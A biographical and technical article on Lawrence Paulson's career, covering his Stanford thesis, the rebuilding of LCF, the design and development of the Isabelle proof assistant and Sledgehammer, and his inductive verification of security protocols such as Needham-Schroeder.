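# Lawrence Paulson: his career and work, from Stanford to Cambridge and Isabelle

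## Education at Caltech and Stanford, and the rewriting of LCF at Cambridge

Lawrence Paulson is an American-British computer scientist, emeritus professor of computational logic at the University of Cambridge and the creator of Isabelle, a widely used proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program in which a person builds a formal proof and the computer checks every step. The user first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, a step called formalisation, and then justifies the theorem by rules of logic simple enough for a machine to apply. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check difficult proofs, and engineers use them to show that a processor or an operating system meets its specification.

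Paulson came to theorem proving after a doctorate on compilers, and his first large contribution was to rebuild LCF, a prover that others had written. He described much of this early history in blog posts some forty years later. Most of it can be checked against his thesis, his technical reports from 1983 to 1985, and a history by his colleague Mike Gordon.

### Caltech and AUTOMATH

MIT offered Paulson an undergraduate place in 1973. He was keen on artificial intelligence, but he chose the California Institute of Technology, where hardly anyone worked on it. In *Memories*, Paulson (2023) still found this decision bizarre. According to his curriculum vitae, he graduated in mathematics in 1977, first in his class, and won a prize for building a 70-chip computer to run Conway's Game of Life.

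In the spring of 1977 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn came to Caltech to teach a course on AUTOMATH, his formal language for mathematics. Paulson recalled in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH* (2021) that he attended the course and talked with de Bruijn privately. The project had begun at Eindhoven in 1967. De Bruijn wrote in *The design of Automath* that its goal was a framework for expressing mathematical theories so that a computer could verify them. Every object in AUTOMATH has exactly one type, and propositions work the same way as types. An author who introduces an element of a type creates a constant or a parameter, and introducing an instance of a proposition creates an axiom or an assumption. A proof can therefore be checked by checking types. AUTOMATH has no built-in logic beyond the structure of the language, so authors supply the logical rules they want in their texts.

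That last feature reappears in Isabelle, and Paulson (2022), in *How Isabelle emerged from the trends of the 1980s*, counted AUTOMATH among Isabelle's sources. Hindsight might have influenced this account, but Paulson (1984) had already mentioned AUTOMATH in *Verifying the Unification Algorithm in LCF*, which describes his first big machine proof. He named the AUTOMATH checking of an entire mathematics textbook as one of the few comparable efforts.

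### The Stanford thesis

From 1977 Paulson was a doctoral student at Stanford under John Hennessy, who suggested that he look into the semantics of programming languages, the exact meaning of their constructs. *A Compiler Generator for Semantic Grammars* (Paulson, 1981) addressed a practical problem. Language designers described their languages in a mixture of formal syntax and English. The English was ambiguous, so compilers for the same language behaved differently, and designers could not try out an idea until somebody had spent years writing a compiler.

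His answer was a program that takes a formal description of a language and produces a compiler for it. The description, called a "semantic grammar", attaches compile-time checks and a meaning to each rule of syntax. For example, the rule for the assignment command, which stores the value of an expression in a variable, requires the variable and the expression to have the same type. The compiler checks this before the program runs. The rule also defines the command's meaning as a mathematical function that takes a state of the computer's memory, evaluates the expression in that state, and returns a new state in which the variable has the resulting value. Defining meanings as functions built from the meanings of the parts is called denotational semantics.

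Paulson's system consisted of a grammar analyser, a universal translator and a stack machine, all written in standard Pascal. The analyser turned a semantic grammar into a file of tables. The translator read those tables and a user's program, and reported errors. It reduced the program's meaning to a single formula and compiled that formula into instructions for the stack machine to execute. The grammar for Pascal was twenty-one pages long and omitted some features, including real numbers and goto statements. Paulson used this grammar to compile and run a seven-page Pascal program that constructs parsers.

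The compilers were very slow, taking about eight seconds a page, twenty-five times as long as Stanford's ordinary Pascal compiler. The compiled programs ran a thousand times slower than normal. Most of the compilation time went on the simplifier. For a seven-page program, the translator took seven seconds to parse the text and build the unsimplified formula, and the simplifier then took forty-seven. One procedure both checked types and optimised code, and Paulson thought that two specialised ones would do better.

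The second delay arose largely because the machine followed the mathematics literally. In denotational semantics an array is a function from positions to values, and an assignment to one element produces a new function instead of altering the old one. If a loop writes 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 into the same element, the machine stores a list of all five updates, though only the last matters. Paulson added a routine that compacted these lists into ordinary arrays, but it took more of the machine's time than anything else. With the routine switched off, a chess-puzzle program ran in 20 seconds instead of 27 but used 7,116 units of storage instead of 169.

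In the thesis, Paulson called the work, and the Pascal compiler in particular, "more successful than I could have imagined". He had some reason to, by the standard of the day. *A Semantics-Directed Compiler Generator*, the short published version, reports that the nearest predecessor, Peter Mosses's SIS, needed several minutes of computer time for a six-line program. A few years later, Ford (1986) recommended the thesis to readers of a compilers newsgroup in *Re: denotational semantics*. Paulson was much harsher in 2022, when he described much of his Stanford work as "genuinely lousy" and found little of it in Isabelle. He was referring to his years there in general, not specifically to the thesis, whose faults he had measured and reported at the time.

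Paulson's time at Stanford connects to his later work in two ways. He heard Robin Milner, the creator of the LCF provers, give a seminar on the programming language ML. In his thesis, Paulson also cites Edinburgh LCF, Milner's system at the time, for its use of a separate language to manipulate formulas, which was close to the division of labour he wanted for his own translator.

### How Edinburgh LCF worked

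LCF stands for Logic for Computable Functions, a logic that Dana Scott devised in 1969 for reasoning about programs and did not publish until 1993. Milner wrote a first proof checker for it at Stanford in 1972. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner then started again at Edinburgh because the Stanford program stored every proof in full, so memory limited the size of proofs, and because users could not easily extend its fixed set of commands.

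Milner's remedy for the second problem was ML, short for "meta language". Users of Edinburgh LCF gave their commands in this complete programming language, so they could write functions to perform repeated sequences of steps. Milner used ML's type system to protect the prover from mistakes in users' code. Theorems have their own abstract type, *thm*, which means that only a fixed set of operations can create them. Those operations are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. A user's program can call the rules in any order, but the type checker rejects it if it uses an arbitrary formula as a theorem. The small part of the code that defines *thm* is the proof kernel, and errors elsewhere in the system cannot produce a false theorem.

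The same device solved the memory problem. Any value of type *thm* must have come from the rules, so the system does not need to keep the proof. Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out earlier steps to make room for later ones.

Inference rules run forwards, from theorems already proved to new ones. People usually work in the other direction, from the statement they want to simpler statements that would suffice. For this Milner introduced tactics. A tactic is an ML function that takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals together with a second function, the validation, which turns proofs of the subgoals into a proof of the goal. Suppose the goal is "A and B":

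1. The tactic for "and", CONJ_TAC, returns the two subgoals A and B, and keeps a validation in reserve.
2. The user proves A and B by whatever means, which yields two values of type *thm*.
3. The validation applies the kernel's rule CONJ to them. CONJ takes a theorem A and a theorem B and returns the theorem "A and B".

The tactic is outside the kernel, so nobody has to trust it. If a badly written tactic reduced "A and B" to A alone, the user would prove A and then find that the validation failed or produced a different theorem. As Paulson (2012) explained in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, an invalid tactic wastes time but does not make the system unsound.

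Because tactics are ordinary ML functions, other functions, which Milner called tacticals, can combine them. THEN applies one tactic and then another to the resulting subgoals, ORELSE tries a second tactic if the first fails, and REPEAT applies a tactic as many times as it can. A short proof script can therefore produce many inferences. Avra Cohn, a doctoral student of Milner's, found that a six-tactic proof about a parser made LCF carry out about eight hundred inferences.

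### Taking LCF apart

Gordon had worked on Edinburgh LCF and moved to Cambridge in 1981. A British research council then funded another LCF project, split between Edinburgh and Cambridge, with one research assistant at each. Paulson took the Cambridge post. In *Memories* (2022), he recalled that Gordon met him at Heathrow when he landed on 2 February 1982. Paulson's curriculum vitae lists the job at the University of Edinburgh, on Milner's project. Gordon's history and the address on Paulson's 1982 conference paper both place him at Cambridge, so the curriculum vitae probably reflects how the grant was organised.

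The system he found was small, with under 10,000 lines of Lisp and about 1,500 of ML, and it was awkward to use. Its logic had "for all", "and" and "implies", but not "or" or "there exists", and it supplied a ready-made tactic only for "for all". Users had to store each subgoal and validation under its own name, such as g_2_1_3, and combine the validations by hand at the end.

Cohn had already written much of what was missing. She was Gordon's wife and the first person to use Edinburgh LCF, and according to Paulson's *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (2018), she gave Paulson her library when he arrived. It held tactics for the other connectives, including the "and" of the example. It also had tools for using a proved implication "P implies Q" forwards, from P to Q, or backwards, reducing the goal Q to the goal P. One of them, RESTAC, took a set of assumptions and drew every conclusion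 that the implications among them allowed. The HOL provers still have a tactic of that name. Paulson extended the library, and forty years later he could no longer say who had written which parts.

Paulson himself made deeper changes to LCF. He extended the logic to full predicate calculus, adding "or" and "there exists", and issued a reference manual, *The revised logic PPLAMBDA* (1983), within about a year. He also wrote a subgoal package that kept track of open goals and stored the validations internally, so that proving the last subgoal produced the finished theorem. His *Tactics and tacticals in Cambridge LCF* described the package in July 1983, which supports the recollection that it was among the first things he did.

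Gordon credited Paulson with two inventions that became standard techniques. One was the conversion, an ML function that takes an expression and returns a theorem stating that it equals another expression. With conversions, rewriting a formula becomes a chain of proved equations. *A higher-order implementation of rewriting* describes how Paulson built LCF's main rewriting tool from small conversions and operators for combining them. Edinburgh LCF's simplifier had been a primitive, a large piece of code that users had to trust. Paulson's version derived every step from the basic rules, so a mistake in its code could not produce a false theorem.

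A theorem continuation is a function that takes a theorem and returns a tactic. Proving "P implies Q" normally means adding P to the assumptions and finding it again later. With a continuation, the user states immediately what to do with P, such as using it to rewrite the goal.

Gérard Huet of the French institute INRIA wanted the system for his own project and shared the work. He and Paulson took turns with the source code, a month at a time, and posted magnetic tapes to each other. At Cambridge the whole department shared one VAX computer with 4 megabytes of memory. The largest gain was in speed, because the new system compiled ML programs, whereas Edinburgh LCF interpreted them line by line. Gordon reckoned that compiling made them about twenty times faster. Paulson recalled achieving this with Huet's help. Gordon gave Huet more credit, writing that he "improved and extended ML", and credited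 Paulson with cleaning up the Lisp code. In 1984 Paulson also thanked Guy Cousineau, who does not appear in either later account, for considerable work on the implementation.

By Paulson's later count, Cambridge LCF had 15,000 lines of Lisp and about 4,900 of ML. In 1984 he had put the ML at over 5,000 lines. Gordon dated the system's completion to around 1985, and Paulson's 140-page manual, *Interactive theorem proving with Cambridge LCF*, appeared in November 1985.

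### Verifying the unification algorithm

Paulson developed the system while using it on a hard problem. Unification means finding values for the unknowns in two expressions that make the expressions equal. With unknowns x and y:

- G(A, x) and G(y, F(y)) both become G(A, F(A)) if y is A and x is F(A).
- G(x, x) and G(y, F(y)) have no solution, because y would have to equal F(y).

Theorem provers, type checkers and Prolog all depend on unification, an algorithm that finds the most general way to make two expressions identical by filling in their unknowns, or reports that none exists. Isabelle later needed a stronger, "higher-order" kind, in which the unknowns may be functions. Zohar Manna, who had introduced Paulson to denotational semantics at Stanford, and Richard Waldinger had published a detailed hand proof that the basic algorithm is correct. It rested on twenty-three propositions and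 corollaries, and the final theorem alone took sixteen pages. Paulson set out to check the whole proof by machine.

The difficult part was to show that the algorithm always stops. To unify two compound expressions, it first unifies their left halves, then applies the solution to the right halves and unifies those. Substitution can make the right halves bigger, so a proof cannot rely on size alone. However, the number of distinct unknowns either falls or stays the same, and when it stays the same, the expressions get smaller. Manna and Waldinger used a single induction over a specially built ordering. LCF had no general principle for such inductions, so Paulson nested one induction inside another, the outer on the number of unknowns and the inner on the structure of an expression.

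Paulson openly described his false starts. He spent several months on machinery for a complicated representation of expressions before seeing that a simpler one would do. He also verified most of the theory using lists to represent sets of unknowns. But joining two lists in a different order gives a different list, and the proofs became so awkward that he went back and defined sets properly. He ended up verifying large parts of the theory two or three times.

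Paulson found only a few errors in Manna and Waldinger's proof, "too trivial to list". They had derived the algorithm from its specification, but the machine proof took it as given, so it confirmed their mathematics without reproducing their method of writing programs. The proof had a larger effect on LCF itself. Paulson began in Edinburgh LCF, which lacked "or" and "there exists", so he added them. He then used the proof as a benchmark for tactics and simplifiers, and those that worked best on it became part of Cambridge LCF. Gordon also said that major case studies drove and tested the system's development, and gave this one as his example.

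### Few users, many descendants

Cambridge LCF itself attracted little interest. Paulson's many incompatible changes annoyed existing users, but he attributed the failure mainly to the logic. Scott's theory of computation, the reason LCF existed, had gone out of fashion.

It also had a practical drawback, which Paulson described in 1984. Every type in the logic contains an extra "undefined" element, representing the result of a computation that never ends. This helped with unification, since he could reason about the algorithm before proving that it stops. But even for simple functions that obviously finish, he had to prove that they do and carry that fact through every later step.

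Gordon wanted to verify computer hardware, for which he did not need LCF's undefined element. He first adapted Cambridge LCF into LCF_LSM, a system for describing circuits, and then into HOL, a prover for higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions and predicates. He kept LCF's syntax but reinterpreted its types as ordinary sets. He reused the type checking and theory management unchanged, and the conversions, tactics and subgoal package with modifications. He chose some of HOL's basic rules to suit the existing code, and admitted that this left the logic with a rather ad hoc foundation. The system became stable in about 1988 as HOL88.

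In his curriculum vitae, Paulson says he built "many subsystems of the HOL proof assistant" in 1982–83. HOL did not yet exist, but Gordon's account supports the substance of the claim. Gordon was a friend and close colleague, though friendship does not explain some of his evidence. When Gordon moved Paulson's simplifier into HOL, he never got the part that handles conditional equations to work, and he later judged that leaving it out had caused HOL's users a great deal of tedious labour.

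Two other provers drew on the same code. Huet used Cambridge LCF for early experiments with the calculus of constructions, the logic that became the basis of Coq. The original version of Nuprl, a prover for constructive type theory, ran on Cambridge LCF's ML subsystem. Paulson is the only source for both claims; Gordon's history covers Huet's work only as far as Caml, the ML dialect his group later developed.

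## Isabelle: how it works and who developed it

### A prover for Martin-Löf's type theory

Isabelle began as a prover for one logic, the constructive type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. In this theory, every proposition is a type whose elements are the proofs of that proposition. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. Paulson learnt the theory on visits to Chalmers University in Gothenburg. He recalled in *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025) that he liked its promise of a systematic way to derive programs and spent several years researching the theory.

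Two LCF-style provers for the theory already existed in 1985. Paulson had a copy of the Chalmers group's code, thought he could do better, and set out to write another. According to Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), the project was only a grant application in 1985, and serious development started in 1986. In an early survey of the system, *Isabelle*, Paulson called its history "a tale of errors, not of a grand design".

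Paulson wanted two features that LCF lacked. The first was goals that could contain unknowns, which unification would fill in as the proof went on, a technique he took from Stefan Sokołowski. The second was tactics that could return several alternative results, so that the prover could go back and try another when one failed, as the programming language Prolog does.

Unknowns suit type theory because a typical goal has the form ?a ∈ A, which means "find an element of the type A", or equivalently a proof of the proposition A. They also let the prover postpone decisions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) gives the example of proving that the first component of a pair c has type A. It is enough to show that c has type A × ?B, where ?B is the type of the second component. The goal does not determine ?B, so it stays open until the form of c determines it.

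Ordinary unification cannot handle the functions in type theory, where a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Such a function has a bound variable, a name that has meaning only inside the function, like the x in "the function that takes x to x + 1". While the function is incomplete, its unknown part may depend on x, so the unknown has to stand for a function too. Paulson overlooked this and wrote "a mountain of code" that did not work.

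The remedy was higher-order unification. Huet had published a procedure for it in 1975 and had once taken Paulson aside at INRIA to explain it. Paulson reckoned he understood about 2 per cent, but he remembered enough to find the paper, and then tried to finish an implementation in three days before Huet came to visit.

Higher-order problems often have several answers. If F is an unknown function and F(3) must equal 3 + 3, then F(x) could be x + x, x + 3, 3 + x, or the constant 3 + 3. Some problems have infinitely many answers, and no procedure can always determine whether an answer exists. Huet's method still worked reliably in practice. Paulson thought this might be because Isabelle gave it only easy cases.

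### Rules as formulas

This tool let Paulson change how a prover represents a rule of logic. In LCF, the rule for "and" required the ML function CONJ, the tactic CONJ_TAC for working backwards, and a validation to connect them. An implementer had to write similar code for every rule of every new logic. In Isabelle, the implementer writes each rule once, as a formula. Unification can then produce a backward step by matching the formula's conclusion to a goal, or a forward step by matching its premises to known theorems.

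The formulas need a language of their own. Isabelle has a fixed meta-logic, in which people state rules, and any number of object-logics, whose rules they state. The meta-logic has only three symbols: ⟹ for "implies", ⋀ for "for all", and ≡ for "equals by definition". Here are the rules for "and" (∧) and "implies" (→) in an object-logic:

- **"And" introduction:** P ⟹ (Q ⟹ P ∧ Q)
- **"And" elimination:** P ∧ Q ⟹ P, and P ∧ Q ⟹ Q
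- **"Implies" introduction:** (P ⟹ Q) ⟹ (P → Q)
- **"Implies" elimination:** (P → Q) ⟹ (P ⟹ Q)

P and Q stand for any formulas. Strictly, each object-level formula should be inside a marker meaning "is true", which connects the two levels, but Isabelle's users rarely see this marker.

Logicians call this style natural deduction. Each connective has its own rules, some for proving statements that contain it and others for using them, and a proof may use temporary assumptions. For example, the rule for introducing "implies" allows one to prove P → Q by assuming P and deriving Q.

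Isabelle has two kinds of implication, one in the meta-logic and one, written →, in the object-logic. A rule of inference is itself an if-then statement, so the meta-logic needs an implication before any object-logic has one. The rule for introducing → also depends on the difference. With two symbols, it reduces proving P → Q to deriving Q from the assumption P. If → did both jobs, the rule would read "if P → Q, then P → Q", which is true but doesn't help prove anything.

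The separation also lets logics share rules. A constructive logic and a classical one can both use the four rules above. The implementer gets the constructive logic by adding a rule that anything follows from a falsehood, and the classical one by adding a rule that P holds if assuming "not P" leads to a falsehood.

This design has limits. An LCF rule can carry out any computation, whereas an Isabelle rule is only a template. Paulson warned that some logics, such as relevance logic, might not fit. A wrongly stated rule is also a danger, because Isabelle will apply it as written. Paulson proved that his formulation of intuitionistic first-order logic, a basic constructive logic, allowed exactly the right theorems. He thought the same argument worked for similar logics, but that others, such as modal logics, would need their own.

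### Proving that "A and B" implies "B and A"

Isabelle stores an unfinished proof as a theorem of the form "subgoals ⟹ goal", meaning that the subgoals are enough to establish the goal. To prove A ∧ B → B ∧ A, it starts with the trivial theorem that the goal implies itself. The proof then goes as follows:

1. "Implies" introduction matches the goal, with A ∧ B for P and B ∧ A for Q. The new subgoal is A ∧ B ⟹ B ∧ A. In other words, the user may now assume A ∧ B and has to prove B ∧ A.
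2. "And" introduction splits B ∧ A. This leaves two subgoals, A ∧ B ⟹ B and A ∧ B ⟹ A. Isabelle copies the assumption into both.
3. For the first subgoal, the user applies the elimination rule P ∧ Q ⟹ Q backwards. Unification sets Q to B, but nothing yet determines P. The subgoal becomes A ∧ B ⟹ ?P ∧ B.
4. The assumption A ∧ B matches ?P ∧ B if ?P is A, which finishes the first subgoal.
5. The other elimination rule turns the second subgoal into A ∧ B ⟹ A ∧ ?Q, and the assumption solves it with B for ?Q.

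No subgoals are left, so the stored theorem is now A ∧ B → B ∧ A. LCF built the theorem only at the end, by running the validations, whereas in Isabelle every intermediate state is already a theorem. A single operation, which joins two rules by unification, produces each state from the last.

Ordinary unification would be enough for this example, but rules for "for all" need higher-order unification, because the statement after "for all x" is an unknown function of x.

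Like LCF, Isabelle does not keep the steps of a proof. If a user stops with some premises still unproved, the result is a new rule, which Isabelle can apply as quickly as the original ones.

### From Isabelle-86 to Isabelle/HOL

The first versions of Isabelle were slow, and trivial subgoals could take minutes. Paulson tried to save time by making expressions share their common parts, but measurements showed that the sharing was using most of the running time. Copying the expressions was simpler and faster. A flaw in the unification search also slowed Isabelle, and he fixed it by changing one line.

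By 1986 Paulson had a usable system, later called Isabelle-86. It joined rules into proof trees, and this naive method could automatically prove about 35 of a standard set of logic problems. But Isabelle-86 had no built-in notion of assumptions, so each logic needed explicit rules for handling them. It was also bad at deriving new rules, a task he compared to threading a needle with wet spaghetti.

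Paulson found a better basis by studying the Edinburgh Logical Framework, another system for describing logics. That framework records every proof as an object. Paulson considered these objects a waste of space and wanted a version without them. He showed the result to Thierry Coquand, a co-inventor of the calculus of constructions, who told him that he had reinvented intuitionistic higher-order logic. This was welcome news because logicians had already worked out its theory. Paulson described the new meta-logic in a 1989 paper, and Isabelle still uses it.

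Constructive type theory was Isabelle's first object-logic, and first-order logics followed. Isabelle/ZF, for Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, shows how one logic can extend another. It starts with intuitionistic first-order logic and adds the classical rule, then the axioms of set theory, and then the axiom of choice.

Higher-order logic, which Gordon's HOL system had made popular, was harder for Isabelle to support. Its users expect the prover to infer types automatically, but Isabelle's rule templates had no way to refer to types that were left implicit. Tobias Nipkow of the Technical University of Munich solved this by sorting types into classes. In first-order logic, for instance, "for all x" may range over numbers but not over functions or truth values. With Nipkow's scheme, an object-logic can declare a class of permitted types, put the natural numbers in it, and specify that lists of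 permitted types also belong to it.

Isabelle/HOL was first released in 1991, and Paulson called it primarily Nipkow's work. Paulson's 1990 survey already mentions a recent implementation of higher-order logic, so there must have been earlier attempts. Paulson built Isabelle to support many logics, but most of its users want only one, and Isabelle/HOL later displaced the other object-logics almost entirely.

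### What Nipkow, Wenzel and others added

Paulson wrote the original system, but others contributed much of what people now use. Besides type classes, Nipkow added a faster form of unification for patterns, a group of higher-order problems identified by the American computer scientist Dale Miller. A pattern has at most one most-general answer, and a program can always find it if one exists. Most of Isabelle's problems are patterns, which supports Paulson's guess about easy cases. Isabelle now tries Nipkow's method first and falls back on Huet's. Nipkow also used patterns to extend the simplifier, which rewrites formulas using known equations, to expressions with bound variables.

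Makarius Wenzel changed how people write proofs. Until the late 1990s an Isabelle proof was a series of ML commands, and a reader could follow it only by running it and looking at the subgoals. In 1999 Wenzel introduced Isar, a language in which the proof itself states the intermediate facts. The proof from the last example could look like this:

```
lemma "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
proof
  assume ab: "A ∧ B"
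  from ab have b: "B" by (rule conjunct2)
  from ab have a: "A" by (rule conjunct1)
  from b a show "B ∧ A" by (rule conjI)
qed
```

Isar ended the LCF tradition of giving commands in ML. Wenzel also developed the current editing environment, which checks a document as the user writes it. He manages the releases too, signing himself Makarius. In *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026*, Makarius (2026) scheduled the latest version for mid-October 2026, and Isabelle's download page now offers it.

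Isabelle grew from 324 kilobytes in 1986 to 133 megabytes in 2019, though much of the increase consists of proof libraries. According to its *What is Isabelle?* page, the system originated at both Cambridge and Munich, and contributors worldwide have since added to it. That is a fair description of the present system, but its underlying meta-logic is Paulson's work.

### Sledgehammer

Paulson returned to automation with Sledgehammer, a tool that sends a goal to automatic provers and turns what they find into an Isabelle proof. Automatic provers such as Vampire can search through far more steps than a person would, but they work in simpler logics and do not help users build large theories. In *Sledgehammer*, Paulson (2022) credited Andrei Voronkov, Vampire's architect, with the idea of linking automatic provers to Isabelle. Paulson probably met him at a conference in Siena in 2001, though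 he described his memories of this as hazy. A grant of about £250,000 paid for the work at Cambridge, where Jia Meng, Claire Quigley and Kong Woei Susanto joined Paulson.

Paulson and Blanchette (2010), in *Three years of experience with Sledgehammer*, presented it as a tool that users could start with a single mouse gesture. With some earlier tools, users had to collect the relevant facts and translate the problem themselves, which Paulson and Blanchette said could easily take hours. Sledgehammer does both jobs:

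1. A filter looks through all the available theorems and selects those likely to help with the goal.
2. Sledgehammer translates the goal and the selected facts from higher-order logic into a simpler logic.
3. Several external provers search for a proof while the user carries on working.
4. When one succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which facts its proof used and ignores the rest of the proof.
5. Metis, a smaller prover by Joe Hurd, searches again with only those facts. Its steps go through Isabelle's kernel.

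The user then receives a short command that calls Metis with the right facts. The Cambridge team had hoped to translate the external proofs, but could not make this work. Metis is much weaker than Vampire, but it can usually find a proof when given exactly the facts it needs.

Sledgehammer became fully operational in 2007. The early version left out much of the type information during translation, because including all of it would have overwhelmed the provers. Without it, the provers sometimes found "proofs" that combined facts about incompatible types. In 2010 Paulson and Blanchette treated this as an acceptable compromise, since Isabelle would reject the bad proofs anyway. By 2022 Paulson considered it the prototype's greatest flaw. The false proofs never endangered Isabelle's soundness, but they did waste users' time.

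Jasmin Blanchette, Sascha Böhme and Nipkow took over the development at Munich. They tested the tool on a large scale and connected it to SMT solvers, another family of provers. Blanchette later worked on translations that are both efficient and sound. Paulson admitted knowing much less about this period, and called the original version "a mess".

### Errors in a system meant to prevent them

Paulson and colleagues attribute the good record of LCF-style provers to their proof kernels, but in his early survey Paulson wrote that LCF's users found a serious bug every year or so, usually involving a clash between bound variables. This was one of his reasons for wanting a generic prover, in which implementers would not have to rewrite such delicate code for each logic.

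Isabelle/HOL has had serious errors too. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a contradiction that followed from definitions the system accepted. They declared a truth value c and a type T whose only elements were "true" and c, and then defined c to mean "T has more than one element". If c is true, T has just one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed those that passed through a type. The rules of inference were sound, but users had to trust the check on definitions as much as the rules.

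A more recent failure occurred outside the kernel. The command "sorry" lets a user skip a proof and come back to it later, and Isabelle should refuse it when building a finished project. The release of December 2025 accepted it by default because of a confusion over the build tool's options, so a project could pass the build with unproved theorems. Makarius (2026) announced a replacement the next month in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*.

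Paulson has long held that users should worry less about soundness bugs than about other mistakes. In a mailing-list discussion started by Schmalz, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. This is one expert's experience, but no kernel can remove the risk he describes, because a prover cannot check whether a definition describes what its author had in mind.

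### The argument over dependent types

Two of Isabelle's main rivals, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, use dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value, as in "vectors of length n". If a program tries to add a vector of length 3 to one of length 4, the type checker rejects it. In Isabelle/HOL, types cannot depend on values, so users have to express such conditions in other ways. For example, John Harrison, a student of Gordon's, found a way to encode a vector's length as a type.

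Supporters argue that dependent types match the way mathematicians already think. *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* (2020) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that mathematicians use dependent types without knowing it. Buzzard chose Lean partly because he wanted students to formalise modern algebraic geometry, which is full of structures that vary with a parameter, such as a ring attached to each open region of a space.

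Another argument is that these systems store each proof as an object, which a separate program can check again later. The lecture slides *Formalization of Mathematics and Dependent Type Theory* add that it is hard to define exactly what a natural-deduction proof is, and that AUTOMATH represented such proofs remarkably well by treating propositions as types.

Paulson considers stored proofs unnecessary in a prover with an LCF-style kernel. In his early survey he wrote out the proof object for the trivial statement "P implies P and P", and it contained six copies of P.

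His second objection is to how these theories treat equality. In Lean and Rocq, two types are the same only if computation reduces them to the same form. A vector of length m + n and one of length n + m therefore have different types, even though the lengths are equal, and the user has to convert between them. When Martin-Löf's followers adopted a similar notion of equality in the 1980s, the change, in Paulson's words, "wrecked most of my work".

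Colleagues used to tell Paulson that serious mathematics was impossible without dependent types. When his group at Cambridge began to formalise advanced mathematics in Isabelle/HOL in 2017, he expected to reach material that higher-order logic could not easily handle, but the group never did. Critics then said that dependent types gave nicer proofs, but Paulson says the critics have never shown this.

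The group's experience counters the claim that dependent types are indispensable, but it does not show that higher-order logic is more convenient. Some of Paulson's criticisms of Lean, such as that it is slow, rest on complaints he has heard from others. In 2022 he also argued that dependent types make automation harder, noting that better-funded groups had not matched Sledgehammer. That argument has weakened, because by 2024 Coq had a comparable tool and one for Lean was on the way. Paulson says he envies Lean's huge community and its Blueprint tool, and he finds it remarkable how quickly that community has formalised a vast amount of mathematics.

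## What Paulson proved with Isabelle

### Security protocols as sets of histories

On his home page, Paulson calls the verification of cryptographic protocols his best-known research. In these protocols, computers on an open network exchange messages to establish each other's identity and agree on secret keys. A protocol may have only two or three messages, but designers often get it wrong because an attacker can combine messages in endless ways and it is hard to say precisely what the protocol should achieve.

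In the 1990s researchers had two popular ways of checking cryptographic protocols. Model checkers searched every state of a small system, which found attacks quickly but required drastic simplifications. Belief logics described what each party could infer from a message, which kept proofs short but missed some flaws. In *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (1998), Paulson took concrete events from model checking and the idea of a guarantee for each message from belief logics.

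His model describes a protocol as the set of all traces that its rules allow. A trace is a list of events such as "A sends message X to B". Each rule allows a particular event to follow if certain others have already happened. The rules never force anyone to act, so the model covers lost messages and crashed machines. It also sets no limit on the number of participants or simultaneous sessions.

Paulson used induction to prove that every trace has a given property. He showed that the empty trace has the property and that every rule preserves it. One rule describes an attacker, the spy, who reads all traffic and holds the private keys of an unspecified set of compromised participants. The other participants also accept the spy as an ordinary user with his own key.

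Three operators define what the spy can learn and send. Each takes a set of messages H:

- **parts H** contains every component of the messages in H, including the contents of encrypted ones, as if anyone could break the ciphers.
- **analz H** contains only what someone could extract from H by splitting messages and decrypting them with keys that are themselves in analz H.
- **synth H** contains every message that someone could build from H by joining items, hashing them, or encrypting them with keys in H. It also includes names and guessable numbers, but no new keys or random secrets.

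Suppose H contains only a secret number N, encrypted. Then N is in parts H but not in analz H. If the decryption key also gets into H, N is in analz H too. The spy can send any message in synth(analz H), meaning anything he can build from what he can decrypt. A secret is safe if it is outside analz H in every possible trace.

Proofs about analz are the hard ones because each encrypted message creates two cases, depending on whether the spy has the key. Paulson proved more than 110 laws about the operators and could reuse them for every protocol. In *Automated Theorem Proving* (2022), he called Isabelle's built-in search for proofs the key to all this work.

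### Where the Needham-Schroeder proof fails

The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol is meant to assure two people, Alice and Bob, of each other's presence. It uses nonces, random numbers that each party invents for a single run. If everyone's public keys are already known, it has three steps:

1. Alice sends Bob her nonce Na and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob replies with Na and his own nonce Nb, encrypted with Alice's public key.
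3. Alice returns Nb, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob could have read the first message, so getting Na back should prove to Alice that he is there. Paulson proved that it does, provided that neither of them is compromised. The five theorems needed 27 commands, and Isabelle checked them in ten seconds.

The matching proof for Bob fails. When Paulson tried to show that Nb stays secret, Isabelle left him with a subgoal that he could not prove. In it, Alice has used Na to start a run with a compromised participant, whom we can call Charlie, and she has received a message containing Na and Nb. The proof requires a contradiction, but these events can all happen:

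1. Alice starts a run with Charlie and sends him Na and her name.
2. Charlie encrypts them with Bob's key and sends them to Bob, posing as Alice.
3. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this message, but he passes it on to her.
4. Alice recognises Na, takes the message for Charlie's answer, and sends Nb back to him.
5. Charlie decrypts Nb and returns it to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

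Gavin Lowe, then at Oxford, had already discovered this attack. He proposed that Bob include his own name in the second message. With this change, the troublesome subgoal contains one message pairing Nb with Charlie's name and another pairing it with Bob's. Since Nb can belong to only one such message, Bob and Charlie must be the same person, which is impossible because one is compromised and the other is not. Most of the old proof script still worked, and the whole analysis took Paulson about 30 hours.

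Paulson argued that Bob's safety should not depend on how carefully Alice chooses her contacts, and that the same thing can happen if she talks to an honest person whose key has been stolen. He was answering the objection that this is no attack, because a person who talks to an enemy cannot expect protection. Needham and Schroeder had designed the protocol to protect honest insiders from outsiders.

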